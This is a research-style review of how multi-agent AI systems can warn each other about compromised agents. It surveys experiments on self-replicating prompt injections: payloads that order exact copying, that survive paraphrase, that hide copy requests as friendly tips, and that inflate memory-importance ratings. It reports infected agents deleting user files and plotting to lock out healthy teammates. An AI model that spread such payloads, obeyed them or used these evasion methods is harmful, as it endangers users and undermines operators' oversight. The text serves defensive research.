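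Security analysts use a simpler precaution when they share dangerous web addresses. They "defang" the address by changing "http" to "hxxp" or putting brackets around a dot. People can still read the address, but email programs need the exact format to turn it into a link, so no one can click it by accident. A language model can restore the address as easily as a human reader can, and if the payload is an ordinary English sentence, changing the punctuation won't disable it. Encoding the sentence doesn't help either, since capable models can decode many common schemes.

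Threat reports also identify malicious files by their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the contents. These are more useful for agents because the runtime can compare the hash of a suspect text with those of stored messages, and nobody can read the payload from the hash. But even a small change in the text produces a different hash, so this method finds only exact copies.

### How much a notice should change the estimate

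When recipients can't test a warning, its value depends on how often healthy and compromised agents send one. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an attacker compromises B in 2% of runs. B sends a notice against itself in 40% of compromised runs, and by mistake in 1% of clean ones. Over 10,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Notice | No notice | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
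| Compromised | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Clean | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 178 | 9,822 | 10,000 |

Of the 178 notices, 80 are correct, so a notice raises the probability of compromise from 2% to about 45%. A notice is strong evidence, but it is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right because clean runs are much more common than compromised ones.

Silence is much less informative than a notice. Of the 9,822 silent runs, 120 are compromised, so the probability of compromise falls only from 2% to about 1.2%. A runtime that relaxed its checks because B hadn't sent a notice would be relying on very weak evidence.

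An attacker can change these rates. If a payload discourages B from reporting, so that B sends notices in only 5% of compromised runs, a notice raises the probability of compromise to about 9%. Suppressing some notices therefore also makes the rest less credible. If the attacker instead provokes false alarms until B sends notices in 10% of clean runs, the probability after a notice is about 7.5%. An operator can't measure the rates once on harmless test pages and expect them to hold during an attack.

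A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the notice would raise the probability from 45% to about 97%. If both came from the same web page, the second would add much less.

### The threshold for sending a notice

Whether to send a notice depends on what it would prevent and what it would interrupt. Let *p* be the probability that B is compromised, *H* the harm that a notice would avert if B is compromised, and *W* the value of the work it would stop if B is clean. A notice is worth sending when:

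*pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

Suppose D is about to send an email that would take 19 hours to put right if it contained a payload. If the notice only delays unread messages for an hour, *W* is 1 and *H* is 19, so the threshold is 5%. If the notice stops the whole team and loses 19 hours of work, the threshold is 50%. At the 45% in the earlier example, delaying the messages is clearly worthwhile but stopping the team is not.

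The threshold also depends on timing. The notice can prevent the email if it arrives before D opens entry 25. Once D has sent the email, the notice might prevent only an hour of further damage, and the threshold for the same one-hour delay rises to 50%. This favors sending a notice that causes little delay early, on modest suspicion, instead of waiting for proof.

There is also a serious case against a low threshold. Suppose a more sensitive B sends notices in 70% of compromised runs and 10% of clean ones. Over 10,000 runs it catches 60 more compromises but sends 882 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra compromise caught. The change is worthwhile only if missing a compromise does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The chance that a notice is correct also drops from 45% to 12.5%, which gives recipients more reason to ignore it. Costa and colleagues thought that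 nobody would deploy automatic worm containment unless its false alarm rate was negligible.

A runtime can ease this conflict by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Shi and colleagues propose a general permission rule for agents that would work here. They multiply the system's trust in the agent's information by its trust in the agent's plan, then divide by the risk of the proposed action. The runtime allows the action if the result is above an upper threshold, refuses it if the result is below a lower one, and asks the user otherwise.

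Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a notice reduces trust in D's information from 0.9 to 0.3, while trust in its plan stays at 0.9. The product is now 0.27. Reading a calendar, with a risk of 0.1, scores 2.7, and sending an outside email, with a risk of 0.9, scores 0.3. If the thresholds are 1 and 2, D may still read the calendar but may not send the email. The calculation is only as reliable as the trust scores, which are hard to estimate, but it shows how a notice could restrict an agent without stopping it altogether.

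### Who should send it, and to whom

A duty to warn makes most sense for whoever knows of a danger and can, with reasonable effort, alert those exposed to it. In a team of agents, B may be the first to suspect a problem, the runtime has a record of which agents have read what, and the operator can contact people outside the system.

In a similar case, Mozilla requires less evidence for reporting a compromised key than for revoking it. A website owner must report a key as compromised on having "reason to believe" that it is, for example because an unauthorised person had access to it. The certificate authority needs evidence before it revokes other people's certificates that use the key, and must then revoke them within 24 hours.

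B should report to the runtime when it reasonably suspects a compromise. The threshold can be low because the report need not interrupt anyone else. The runtime then decides whether to notify other agents, and shouldn't wait for B's report if the runtime's log already shows that B opened a hostile page. A 24-hour deadline would be far too long where agents wake every few minutes.

The runtime should send the notice to every agent that has read, or might soon read, a suspect output or anything other agents derived from one. In the example, these agents are C and D. A assigns the tasks, so it also needs to know that B is unavailable. Warning an agent that has no connection with B's work does little good and makes a false alarm more disruptive.

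The operator remains responsible for the whole arrangement and must check for problems even if B is required to report them, because B can fail to notice an attack or follow an instruction to stay silent. If D has emailed a customer, the operator also has to decide whether to warn that customer, who can't see the runtime's log.

### Detecting trouble without a notice

In the illustrative figures, B sends no warning in 120 of the 200 compromised runs, so recipients need some protection that doesn't depend on one.

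Websites can limit their dependence on revocation by using short-lived certificates. *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates* (Housley, 2024) explains that such a certificate expires in less time than it would take to detect a compromise, report it and distribute the revocation. Certificate authorities often publish no revocation information for these certificates. A runtime could similarly let trust in B expire after a few minutes unless an outside check renewed it. An attacker who silenced B would then benefit only until the trust expired. B must not be able to renew the trust itself, since this would amount to an "all clear" from a suspect agent.

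Recipients can also judge each message as it arrives. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed A-Trust, a method that examines a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight it gives each earlier token. They built a dataset of over 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had exactly one of six faults: it was factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.

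For each message, the researchers recorded how much attention each of the model's attention heads gave it, averaged across layers. They trained a simple statistical classifier for each fault. A monitoring system blocks a message if any of the six classifiers' scores exceeds its limit. The monitor can run on a separate model, so the receiving agent doesn't have to read the message first.

In tests on teams of agents answering questions and writing code, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack, the task and how the agents were connected. It also flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages in attack-free runs where the team got the right answer. Asking a model to rate the messages directly caught about 50% to 68%. An earlier test showed a similar gap, which He and colleagues interpret as a mismatch between what a model registers internally and what it reports. But that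 test compared the attention of a small Llama model with the written ratings of GPT-4o, so it doesn't show a mismatch within either model.

Against an attack that intercepts and rewrites messages, the protection cut the success rate from 94.6% to 23.5% on physics questions in a fully connected team. He and colleagues put the loss of accuracy in attack-free runs below 2%, but their own results include a larger loss on programming tasks in a fully connected team, where the error rate rose from 28.7% to 32.8%.

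A single flagged message is still weak evidence when attacks are rare. If A-Trust catches 80% of malicious messages and flags 8% of clean ones, and 2% of all messages are malicious, a flag raises the probability that a message is malicious to about 17%. If a notice has already raised that probability to 45%, and the flag is independent of the notice, the flag raises it to about 89%. The score could therefore supply some of the corroboration an accusation needs.

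He and colleagues also keep a record for each agent and remove any agent with faults in more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. This caught every malicious agent in their tests and removed no healthy ones. But their malicious agents misbehaved persistently. A self-replicating injection needs only one successful message to spread, so it could reach many agents long before the record was complete.

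The attacks in these tests altered messages or introduced errors, and none was a self-replicating injection. The six faults mostly concern the quality of a message, and a payload can be clear, relevant and well written. If it looks like an ordinary house-style rule, the classifiers may not flag it. The monitor might also block a genuine warning, which could look irrelevant in the middle of a maths problem. The runtime should therefore deliver compromise notices through a separate channel that the monitor does not control.

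## Experiments on retelling: which injections survive quotation, summary and paraphrase

A recipient that believes a compromise notice may also want to know what the attack looked like, so it can recognise the same text elsewhere. But a retelling of the attack might itself work as an injection. The best evidence comes from attack research, where agents copy, reword or summarise a payload as they pass it on. None of these experiments measured what a payload does when a warning quotes or describes it.

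### Copying a payload down a chain

In Lee and Tiwari's 2024 experiments, the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page containing the payload, and later agents worked as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. They combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and malicious links) to make 360 test cases, which they ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared an injection that told every agent to repeat the whole payload with one that only made the first agent give the second an order.

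When agents saw only part of the message history, the injection without a copying instruction rarely got past the second agent. The self-replicating injection went further, but it succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history. Data theft requires at least three agents to cooperate, and in longer chains with full history the non-replicating injection did about 8% better at it on average, probably because each agent had less to do.

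The summariser did not reliably filter out the payload. An agent that obeys the payload stops doing its own job, so an infected summariser repeats the text instead of shortening it. An operator who adds a summarising agent to clean up messages relies on that agent to resist the injection.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents, which talked in random pairs. They infected one agent by replacing its standing instructions and watched the payload spread. The number of infected agents followed a logistic curve, in which new infections appear at a rate proportional to:

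*I* × (1 − *I*/*N*)

Here *I* is the number of infected agents and *N* is the total. In a town of 50, the formula gives 4.5 when 5 agents are infected, 12.5 when 25 are, and 4.5 again when 45 are. Spread slows at the end because most infected agents meet others that already have the payload.

The payload took an average of 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in a town of 50, a little over twice as long for five times as many agents.

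### Better models can make better copies

Lee and Tiwari found that attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising them. When self-replicating attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the payload in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's failures were more often accidental, such as copying only part of the payload, doing nothing or producing an error. Once GPT-4o accepted the payload, it copied the text and carried out the tasks more accurately than GPT-3.5.

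This probably applies to warnings too. A capable agent that tries to report an attack in full is more likely to reproduce a working payload than a weaker agent, which might garble it.

Later experiments don't show a simple relationship between capability and resistance. In the "virus chain" experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every payload and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly all of them, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The team developed its payloads on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so payloads aimed at other models might give different results.

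### How rewording weakens a payload

*AgentWorm*, which an earlier version called ClawWorm, compares stored payloads with ones that a model has to write out again. Its researchers attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, running on five models. An infected agent could pass on the payload in three ways:

- **Web link:** it shares the address of a page that contains the payload.
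- **Skill:** it recommends a third-party add-on that contains the payload.
- **Direct message:** its model writes out the payload for the next agent.

The team combined these with three harmful tasks and ran 50 trials of each combination on each model, 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded only if the victim saved the payload in its configuration, ran it after a restart and passed it on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. The rate was 82% with skills, 55% with direct messages and 51% with links, and it ranged from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5.

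They then ran 30 chains for each method, with a maximum of five hops:

| Method | What the agent sends | Success per hop | Mean chain length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Name of a stored package | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| Web link | Address of a stored page | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Direct message | Text written by its model | 74% | 3.0 hops |

Small differences in the success rate per hop compound. If the rates stayed constant, a payload with a 96% chance of getting through each hop would have an 82% chance of getting through all five, compared with 22% for one with a 74% chance per hop.

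In the direct messages, an order from a coordinator gradually became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for changing the configuration became vaguer. This happened even though the infected agent asked its victim to paste back the saved text, compared it word by word and sent corrections.

The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. For instance, agents may trust an add-on more than a message. But on Minimax-M2.5, the default model in these experiments, direct messages had the highest success rate for a single infection, at 96%, compared with 66% for links, so distrust probably doesn't explain why message chains were shorter.

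*AgentWorm* also projects the spread through 40,000 agents by multiplying each agent's contacts per cycle by the single-infection success rate. With five contacts and a 40% success rate, each infected agent would initially infect two others. The projection uses the same rate at every hop, so it overstates the spread through direct messages if they keep losing meaning as agents pass them on.

### What changes and what survives

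Papadopoulos and colleagues followed these changes in more detail. In their virus chain, an infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns to act and exchange messages. The runtime then wiped their contexts and left only their files. At every start, it loaded one of these, an identity file describing the agent's character and goals, into the standing instructions. If a judge model found that the clean agent had become infected, that agent met new clean agents in the next round.

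To find payloads that worked, the researchers had a model write variants, tested them over two hops and used the best ones to produce more. Some payloads promoted a belief, and others contained instructions for agents to follow.

The beliefs often changed as agents passed them on. In one chain, the claim that agents owed their existence to American technology became a note that they depended on Linux and standard processors. In another, an argument for AI rights disappeared, but agents kept inviting each other to join a "chain of minds". The infection rate did not necessarily fall as the belief faded.

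Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Agents were reluctant to overwrite their default identity files, so they blended the new belief with the old instructions. They also retold the message in their own words, and over several hops the message tended to become more acceptable to the agents repeating it. A payload can therefore lose its original purpose but still spread, and a filter that checks a paraphrase only for the original harmful aim could miss it.

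The search for better payloads showed that ordering agents to copy the text exactly was a remedy for drift. The researchers compare these payloads to quines, programs that print their own source code. Each of the four action payloads used this method, with instructions to advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a version-control tool, delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant.

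This shows that exact copying works, but not that it is necessary. A language model proposed the variants and tended to make them explicit. The researchers acknowledge that their method was unlikely to find a payload that spread without an obvious order to do so.

### Summaries and deliberate paraphrases

An attacker can also design a payload to survive being reworded. Zha and Wang automated this with three models. The first wrote candidate payloads, and the second summarised, paraphrased or compressed them as a working agent might. The third judged whether the result still served four aims:

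- staying in an agent's stored files
- spreading to other agents
- causing the intended effect, such as the use of a tool
- keeping any essential names or markers

The optimised payloads kept more of the meaning of their instructions to persist and spread than ordinary ones, but their exact wording was still fragile under strong compression or paraphrase. Zha and Wang publish no retention rates and withhold the payloads while developers fix the affected frameworks, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is. A judge may also recognise that meaning in a summary that no agent would obey.

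In a separate test, they report 100% compliance over one hop and over several, on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They do not state the number of trials, and both models are old by 2026 standards. The results suggest that summarizing a text does not make it safe just by shortening it, but we can't estimate from them how often a summary would infect a current agent.

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide better evidence on paraphrase. They noticed that many of their payloads had an odd style, full of "resonance", "protocols" and networks of "nodes". To test whether the style mattered, they had Claude rewrite the payloads without it, but otherwise as faithfully as possible, and tested the new versions over five hops.

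The rewritten action payloads generally spread about as well as the originals, so a faithful paraphrase can be as infectious as the original text. There were exceptions in both directions: after rewriting, the cryptocurrency advertisement spread much less on Gemini 3 Flash, and the installation script spread much more on Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewriting usually weakened the payloads that promoted beliefs, especially the harmful ones.

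Some payloads did not survive looser retelling. The same researchers built an imitation social network where agents read and wrote posts. The payload now had to compete with other posts, and an infected agent had to pass it on in a post of its own. Some payloads infected a first agent, but its posts never infected a second. In one case, an agent turned a request to create a file and change the identity file into a long reflection on what it means to welcome newcomers.

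The team had some success only when an installation script overwrote the victim's identity file directly, so the victim no longer had to copy the payload. The victim's posts then infected another Gemini 3 Flash agent about 60% of the time. The rate was about 5% on GPT-5.4, and the method did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Casual retelling therefore often weakens a payload, but an agent writing a compromise notice would try to be accurate and complete, so its account would be more like Claude's faithful rewrites than the rambling posts. The notice also needs to preserve the important details, which in a self-replicating injection include the instruction to copy it.

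### Where the recipient stores the text

A retold payload is more dangerous if the recipient saves it somewhere that will influence its later behaviour. For the four action payloads, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared infected agents that had stored the payload in their identity file with those that had stored it elsewhere:

| Where the sender stored it | Next agent infected | Sender failed to spread it | Recipient did not adopt it |
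| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap comes from senders that never passed the payload on. The runtime didn't load the other files automatically, so the agents often missed or dismissed the instruction. When the sender did try to spread the payload, the recipient became infected in about 71% of cases in the first group and 55% in the second.

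A payload keeps spreading if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. This takes two contacts per infected agent at a 55% success rate and six at 17%. Moving the text out of the identity file would therefore help, though infection would still be possible.

However, the agents chose where to store the payload, and only 12% of the infected ones put it in another file. Those agents may have been warier, or may have saved a weaker version, so the location might explain only part of the difference. Even so, a runtime that delivers a notice quoting the payload should at least keep the notice out of any file it loads automatically.

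Retrieval systems create another risk. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns, software gave agents three memories at a time, chosen by relevance, age and a model's rating of their importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the payload an average rating of 1.94, but the average rose to 10 when the researchers added a line telling the rating model to give it the highest score. Without that line, the infection died out after three turns.

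The payload influenced the model that organised the agents' memories as well as the agents that read them. The same could happen if a runtime used a model to rank notices by urgency or shorten them before delivery, because that model would also read any payload quoted in a notice.

Refusing a harmful order doesn't always stop an agent from spreading it. In the *AgentWorm* trials, Kimi-K2.5 saved the payload 65% of the time, passed it on 55% of the time and carried out its harmful task 48% of the time. The researchers call agents that spread the payload without running it "asymptomatic carriers". A careful agent might ignore an order quoted in a notice, then forward the notice to an agent that obeys the order.

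### Influence without a visible instruction

All of these payloads contain some kind of request, but *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studies influence that doesn't need one. As Papadopoulos and colleagues describe it, an agent's preferences among animals shift after an ordinary discussion containing specially selected tokens. That agent can then shift other agents' preferences without either side noticing.

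The method builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. A reviewer who searches such text for suspicious instructions would find nothing to remove. Checking a contaminated agent's free-text warning for instructions may therefore not be enough.

The danger to notices is still speculative. This work doesn't show that a compromise notice can pass on even a preference for an animal, which is much simpler than an instruction to copy a text or use a tool. Rewriting the warning might remove the selected tokens, but an affected agent might also produce new ones. A notice with a few fixed codes leaves much less room for this kind of influence, particularly if the runtime chooses the codes.

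### Five ways to refer to a payload

To tell agent D about the text that reached C in entry 18, the runtime could quote the text, quote it with special marks, paraphrase it, give its category or point to a copy that D can't open.

| Form | What may leak | What D can do with it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation | The whole payload | Search for the same wording and study the attack | Direct for complete payloads, but not inside warnings |
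| Marked quotation | The whole payload, if D ignores the marks | The same, with a reminder that the text is data | Direct for marked messages between agents |
| Paraphrase | Any orders that survive, and possibly hidden bias | Recognise similar attacks in other words | Direct for rewritten payloads, but not for descriptions |
| Category code | A few bits | Choose a suitable precaution | Inferred from systems that restrict what models can pass on |
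| Pointer to a sealed copy | The entry number, unless the seal fails | Ask the runtime to compare other texts with it | Direct for the danger of links that agents can open |

Quotation gives D the most information but also exposes it most to the injection. Agents often obeyed complete payloads. In *AgentWorm*, direct messages had a 55% success rate. A warning around the quotation might reduce the danger, but describing the text frankly doesn't guarantee that D will resist it. In one conversation that Papadopoulos and colleagues report, the sender admitted that the payload used "pressure language", and the recipient still adopted it.

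Repeating the quotation adds to the risk. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate in *AgentWorm* rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after up to three. Those attempts were meant to persuade the victim, so repeating a warning would probably have a smaller effect. But an operator who resends the notice to make sure D has seen it would also give the payload another chance to work.

Lee and Tiwari's defence tests provide the closest evidence on marked quotation. Putting delimiters around text from other agents, or repeating the user's instructions around it, stopped almost no attacks. Inserting a special symbol into the text stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers reworked the payload to counter the symbol. Combining the symbol with a label naming the sending agent blocked all their attacks, though they caution that automatically generated payloads might get through.

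A paraphrase can repeat the payload's orders in new words, or it can report that the text contained orders. The rewritten payloads in the virus chain repeated the orders. A description such as "Entry 18 told its reader to store and forward it" may well be safer because it doesn't address D. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes wrote such descriptions when it refused to spread a payload, but the researchers did not measure whether the descriptions could infect a more susceptible agent.

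Unlike the safer forms, a paraphrase can help D recognise the same attack in different words. But whoever writes it has to read the payload first, so an agent would be contaminated before it started writing. A person could write the paraphrase after inspecting the entry, but this would take too long for the first notice.

A category code gives D less information. With eight possible codes, a warning could identify the entry as a self-copying text, an attempt to steal data or a request to change a configuration file. D could then avoid the relevant action, but it couldn't tell whether a passage in another file came from the same attack. Jacob and colleagues tested a bug-fixing agent that received only fixed categories and numbers. Their experiment suggests that agents can work with such codes, although it concerned bug reports rather than warnings.

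A pointer to a sealed copy fills part of this gap. The notice contains only the entry's number, 18, and the runtime doesn't show the entry to any agent that could act on it. If D finds a suspicious passage elsewhere, it can have the runtime check whether the passage matches the sealed copy. The check is an opaque read in Zha and Wang's sense, so it doesn't expose D to the sealed text.

The runtime has to enforce the seal, because telling D not to open entry 18 would work only if D followed the instruction. The web links in *AgentWorm* were also pointers, but agents could open them, and the attack succeeded in 51% of those trials. A link also preserves the payload exactly, so a pointer that agents can open could be worse than a poor paraphrase.

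A category code with a sealed pointer seems the best choice for an automatic notice. It lets D take precautions without seeing the payload, and keeps the full text for an investigator. No experiment has compared the five forms directly, so this conclusion rests mainly on how little text the notice can carry.

### Why a hash misses reworded payloads

The simplest way for the runtime to match other texts against the sealed copy is to compare hashes, but only exact copies will have the same hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, converts a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.

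The hash function is designed to scramble its input, so changing one letter alters about half of the bits in the hash. The hashes of two almost identical payloads therefore differ as much as those of two unrelated texts, and the runtime can't use them to measure how close a payload came to matching.

Even an exact copy of the payload can escape hash matching if the agent adds a greeting, because the hash of the whole message then differs from the hash of the payload alone. The runtime can reduce this problem by hashing each paragraph or code block separately, but that also fails if the agent merges two paragraphs.

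A hash would be fairly safe to include in the notice. An attacker could try many versions of a payload until its hash began with chosen characters, but each extra character makes the search 16 times longer. Fixing eight characters would take about four billion attempts, and eight characters aren't enough for a useful instruction. Still, D doesn't need the hash if the runtime does the matching.

To test how much payloads change over a longer chain, Papadopoulos and colleagues followed the four action payloads for 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop. They erased everything except the identity file between meetings to make the changes easier to trace. For each surviving payload, they then calculated the proportion of 6-grams (runs of six consecutive words) that also appeared in the original.

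Small edits affect this measure less than they affect a hash. A text of 100 words has 95 six-word runs. Changing one word in the middle affects six of them, so the other 89, or 94%, still match. But if someone changes every sixth word, every run contains a changed word and the match falls to zero, although five-sixths of the text is the same.

All four payloads reached the twentieth hop. For the altered version-control tool and the file deletion, most surviving copies were identical to the original, so hash matching could still have found many of them. The installation script survived mainly in a shortened version. Copies of the cryptocurrency advertisement fell into two groups, one that drifted gradually from the original and one that no longer resembled it.

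The researchers then tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each. Some versions of the advertisement and the installation script were more infectious than the originals. Successful changes included crediting the text to a named agent, adding a list of agents that had passed it on, and replacing an order to act immediately with a milder conditional instruction. Some versions of the advertisement encouraged later agents to change the text. A runtime that blocked only exact copies would remove the original payload but let versions like these spread.

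## Experiments on warnings: what agents do when told of an infection

When the runtime misses a reworded payload, the agent that reads it has to recognise it on its own. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether a few sentences of advice would help. They put a warning in a clean agent's identity file and then let the agent interact with an infected one.

The warning was very effective, but it differed from a compromise notice. It was among the agent's standing instructions before the meeting and named no suspect. A compromise notice arrives later and concerns a particular agent, whose messages the recipient may already have read and acted on. In some conversations from the same experiments, one agent told another about a payload. These are closer to a notice, but the researchers published them as examples and gave no rates.

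### A warning given in advance

In the added paragraph, the researchers told the agent that a fair number of other agents had caught "mind viruses", meaning patterns of thought or goals that try to spread themselves. They told it that any request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent is a mind virus, and asked it to refuse such requests and help stop the spread. They generated the paragraph in one attempt and didn't tune it.

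Without the warning, the four action payloads spread easily. An agent whose identity file held only the payload tried to spread it in 99% of meetings and infected 61% of the agents it met, so almost all its failures came from the other agent declining. With the warning, none of the payloads spread.

Papadopoulos and colleagues don't state how many meetings that result covers. If they ran 20 per payload, as they usually did in full tests, there were 80 in all. Zero infections in 80 meetings would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. In their summary they claim "near-total" immunity, which is probably the better description.

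Other text in the identity file protected agents much less. The default file tells the agent that it has access to someone's private life and should treat that with respect. In one conversation, an agent read this advice but still deleted the user's research notes, personal budget and login credentials, because the payload described them as rubbish left by a previous user. Giving agents a detailed personality, such as a pirate or a zen master, didn't protect them either. The successful warning described the pattern to look for, whereas the default advice relied on the agent to recognise that deleting the files was disrespectful.

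The warning can also protect a group in which some agents lack it. Suppose each infected agent meets *k* others, infects a proportion *p* of the unwarned ones and never infects a warned one. If a share *w* of agents have the warning, each infected agent infects *kp*(1 − *w*) others on average. The infection dies out when that number is below one, which requires:

*w* > 1 − 1/(*kp*)

If agents with the payload in their identity files pass it on in 55% of attempts, about 64% of agents would need the warning to stop the spread when each has five contacts, and about 82% when each has ten. The formula assumes that agents meet at random. If the unwarned agents mostly talk to one another, the payload can persist among them. An operator who controls the whole system has little reason to leave any agent out, since adding the warning paragraph takes almost no effort.

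### Trying to get past the warning

A defence that stops existing payloads may fail against new ones designed to beat it. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated their search for effective payloads, this time against agents that had the warning. A language model read the full record of each failed conversation, including the target's reasons for refusing, and revised the payload. They ran this search only on Claude Haiku 4.5.

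None of the more than 150 payloads had spread beyond one hop after 15 generations. In the vast majority of cases, the infected agent couldn't persuade even its first partner. Occasionally the partner carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on.

Those exceptions matter if the action is harmful. An agent that runs an attacker's script has been compromised even if it never mentions the script to anyone. The warning is meant to stop the injection from spreading, but an attacker who needs only one victim, such as the agent that can send outside mail, may have no reason to write a payload that requests copying.

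One revised version of the cryptocurrency advertisement infected its first target about 5% of the time. The original described the copying as a tradition that agents must keep alive, while the revision presented it as a practical tip for colleagues who lose their memory between sessions. The search had begun to produce versions that disguised the request the warning tells agents to look for.

A longer search might have gone further, because this one was poor at detecting small successes. The researchers normally scored a candidate by running three meetings at each of two hops. A payload with a 5% success rate would fail its first three meetings 86% of the time. The scoring gave partial credit for an attempt to spread the payload or for a partial infection, which would have helped somewhat, but the search could still have discarded a weak payload that was worth improving.

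In a second search method, the coding agent Claude Code revised one payload at a time after studying the conversations. This method found a file-deletion payload that spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 after the main method had failed to find one. The researchers don't report using the second method against the warning.

### When one agent tells another

Some agents in these experiments warned others without being told to. Before one conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers put the installation-script payload in the first agent's identity file. That agent recognised the payload as an attempt at manipulation and decided to tell its partner.

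The first agent told its partner that the file contained instructions to run an unverified script from the internet and to copy the same instructions to other agents. It listed the signs that had made it suspicious and suggested that its partner check its own file, but it left out the command and the script's address. The second agent checked its file, found it clean and said it would tell the user. The first agent then recorded the incident in its memory.

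This is close to a good free-text notice. It describes the orders without issuing them, and it asks for a harmless action that the recipient can verify. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every payload, so the second agent would probably have avoided infection without the warning. The first agent was also contaminated in Zha and Wang's sense. Its runtime would have had to rely on it to leave the command out, and a weaker model might have pasted the whole block as evidence.

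In the second kind of case, an agent that had received the advance warning met an infected agent and persuaded it to remove the payload. Afterwards, the infected agent's identity file contained a short account of the attack, which credited the other agent with catching it. The file also contained new rules, including one against blindly following instructions in the file itself and another to consult other agents when unsure.

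Papadopoulos and colleagues report that such cures happened "in many cases", but they don't give a rate or say whether cured agents stayed cured after their next restart. Still, this is the most encouraging evidence in the study for peer notices, because another agent made the correction after the infection had taken hold.

The cure also worked the same way as the infection, with one agent convincing another to rewrite its identity file. An attacker could imitate this by telling a healthy agent that its file is infected and offering a replacement. The new rule about consulting other agents could make this attack easier. A safer notice would request a restore, and the runtime would supply a clean copy of the file that no agent had written.

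Frankness failed in a third conversation. An agent infected with the cryptocurrency payload resolved to be honest with its partner and not to pressure it. It described the file it kept finding and asked whether the partner wanted to see the full protocol. The partner was interested and said the honesty made the idea more appealing, but warned that it would refuse anything deceptive.

The infected agent then sent the complete payload. It said it had noticed the "pressure language" and kept it "for chain-of-custody transparency". The partner praised the protocol for being open about its tactics, created the advertisement, and saved the payload in its identity file with a note that it had freely chosen to continue.

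The sender recommended taking part, so this wasn't a failed warning. But it shows that telling a recipient about manipulation is not enough if the message also contains and endorses the payload. The partner treated the disclosure as a reason to trust the sender. A notice that quotes an injection and carefully lists its tricks might get the same response from a susceptible reader, although a clear recommendation to refuse would presumably help.

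The conversations differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the warning, including their payloads and the recipients' standing instructions. A direct test would use one susceptible model and one payload, and vary only whether a peer sent a warning first, whether the warning quoted the payload, and what the peer asked the recipient to do. It would need a group that received no warning to show whether the warning caused any refusals.

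### False accusations from infected agents

Infected agents also warned one another about healthy ones. In the coding teams run on Gemini 3 Flash, Papadopoulos and colleagues gave one agent a payload promoting either AI supremacy or the dominance of a particular country. The agents often then discussed converting or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined.

In one run, an agent told another that a third agent was now officially a hostile artefact and that every change the third agent made to the code was an attack. It told the recipient to work with another teammate to lock the third agent out. In a different run, an agent treated a teammate's silence as disobedience. It called on the others to isolate that teammate and to ignore or overwrite anything the teammate sent except an acknowledgement of the payload's authority.

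Like a compromise notice, these messages name a suspect, describe its outputs as dangerous and tell recipients what to do. They came from both the agent the researchers had infected and agents that had started clean. The researchers counted how often agents made such plans, which is not the same as how often they managed to shut a teammate out.

The second message could also have stopped a genuine warning. If the silent agent had worked out what was going on and written to the others, they would already have had instructions to disregard it. An agent reading only its inbox would see an accusation against the silent agent and perhaps one in return, and would have no good way to choose between them without the runtime's log.

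### What suspicion costs

Agents can become wary without hearing about viruses. In another version of the meetings, Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents that they had signed up to a network where they would talk to a series of other agents. This small change lowered infection rates substantially. One agent was willing to review the installation command independently but refused to save the protocol in its identity file or pass it on. Its reasons were that it couldn't verify the sender, the messages might be forged, and the appeal to an accepted standard looked like a way to bypass its judgement.

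All of those objections apply equally to a real compromise notice from an unfamiliar agent. The advance warning also covers any message that asks the recipient to do something and pass the request on. A notice that tells D to stop reading B's messages and to inform C fits that description, so a warned agent that follows the rule should refuse to forward it. The runtime should therefore deliver the notice to every recipient itself, and the text shouldn't ask anyone to pass it on.

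A warned agent may also refuse ordinary work. In one of the refusals, the agent told its partner that it had flagged the first message as a possible mind virus, and apologised in case the message was a legitimate test of the system. It was right to refuse, but the researchers didn't measure how often warned agents refuse harmless requests, such as a message asking a team to adopt a new file format and tell the others.

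Peigne-Lefebvre, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied this drawback in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated agents working together in a chemical facility, where an attacker compromised one agent and malicious instructions then spread from it to the rest. They tested two versions of a general safety instruction and two "vaccines", which were false memories, planted in advance, of the agent receiving malicious input and handling it safely.

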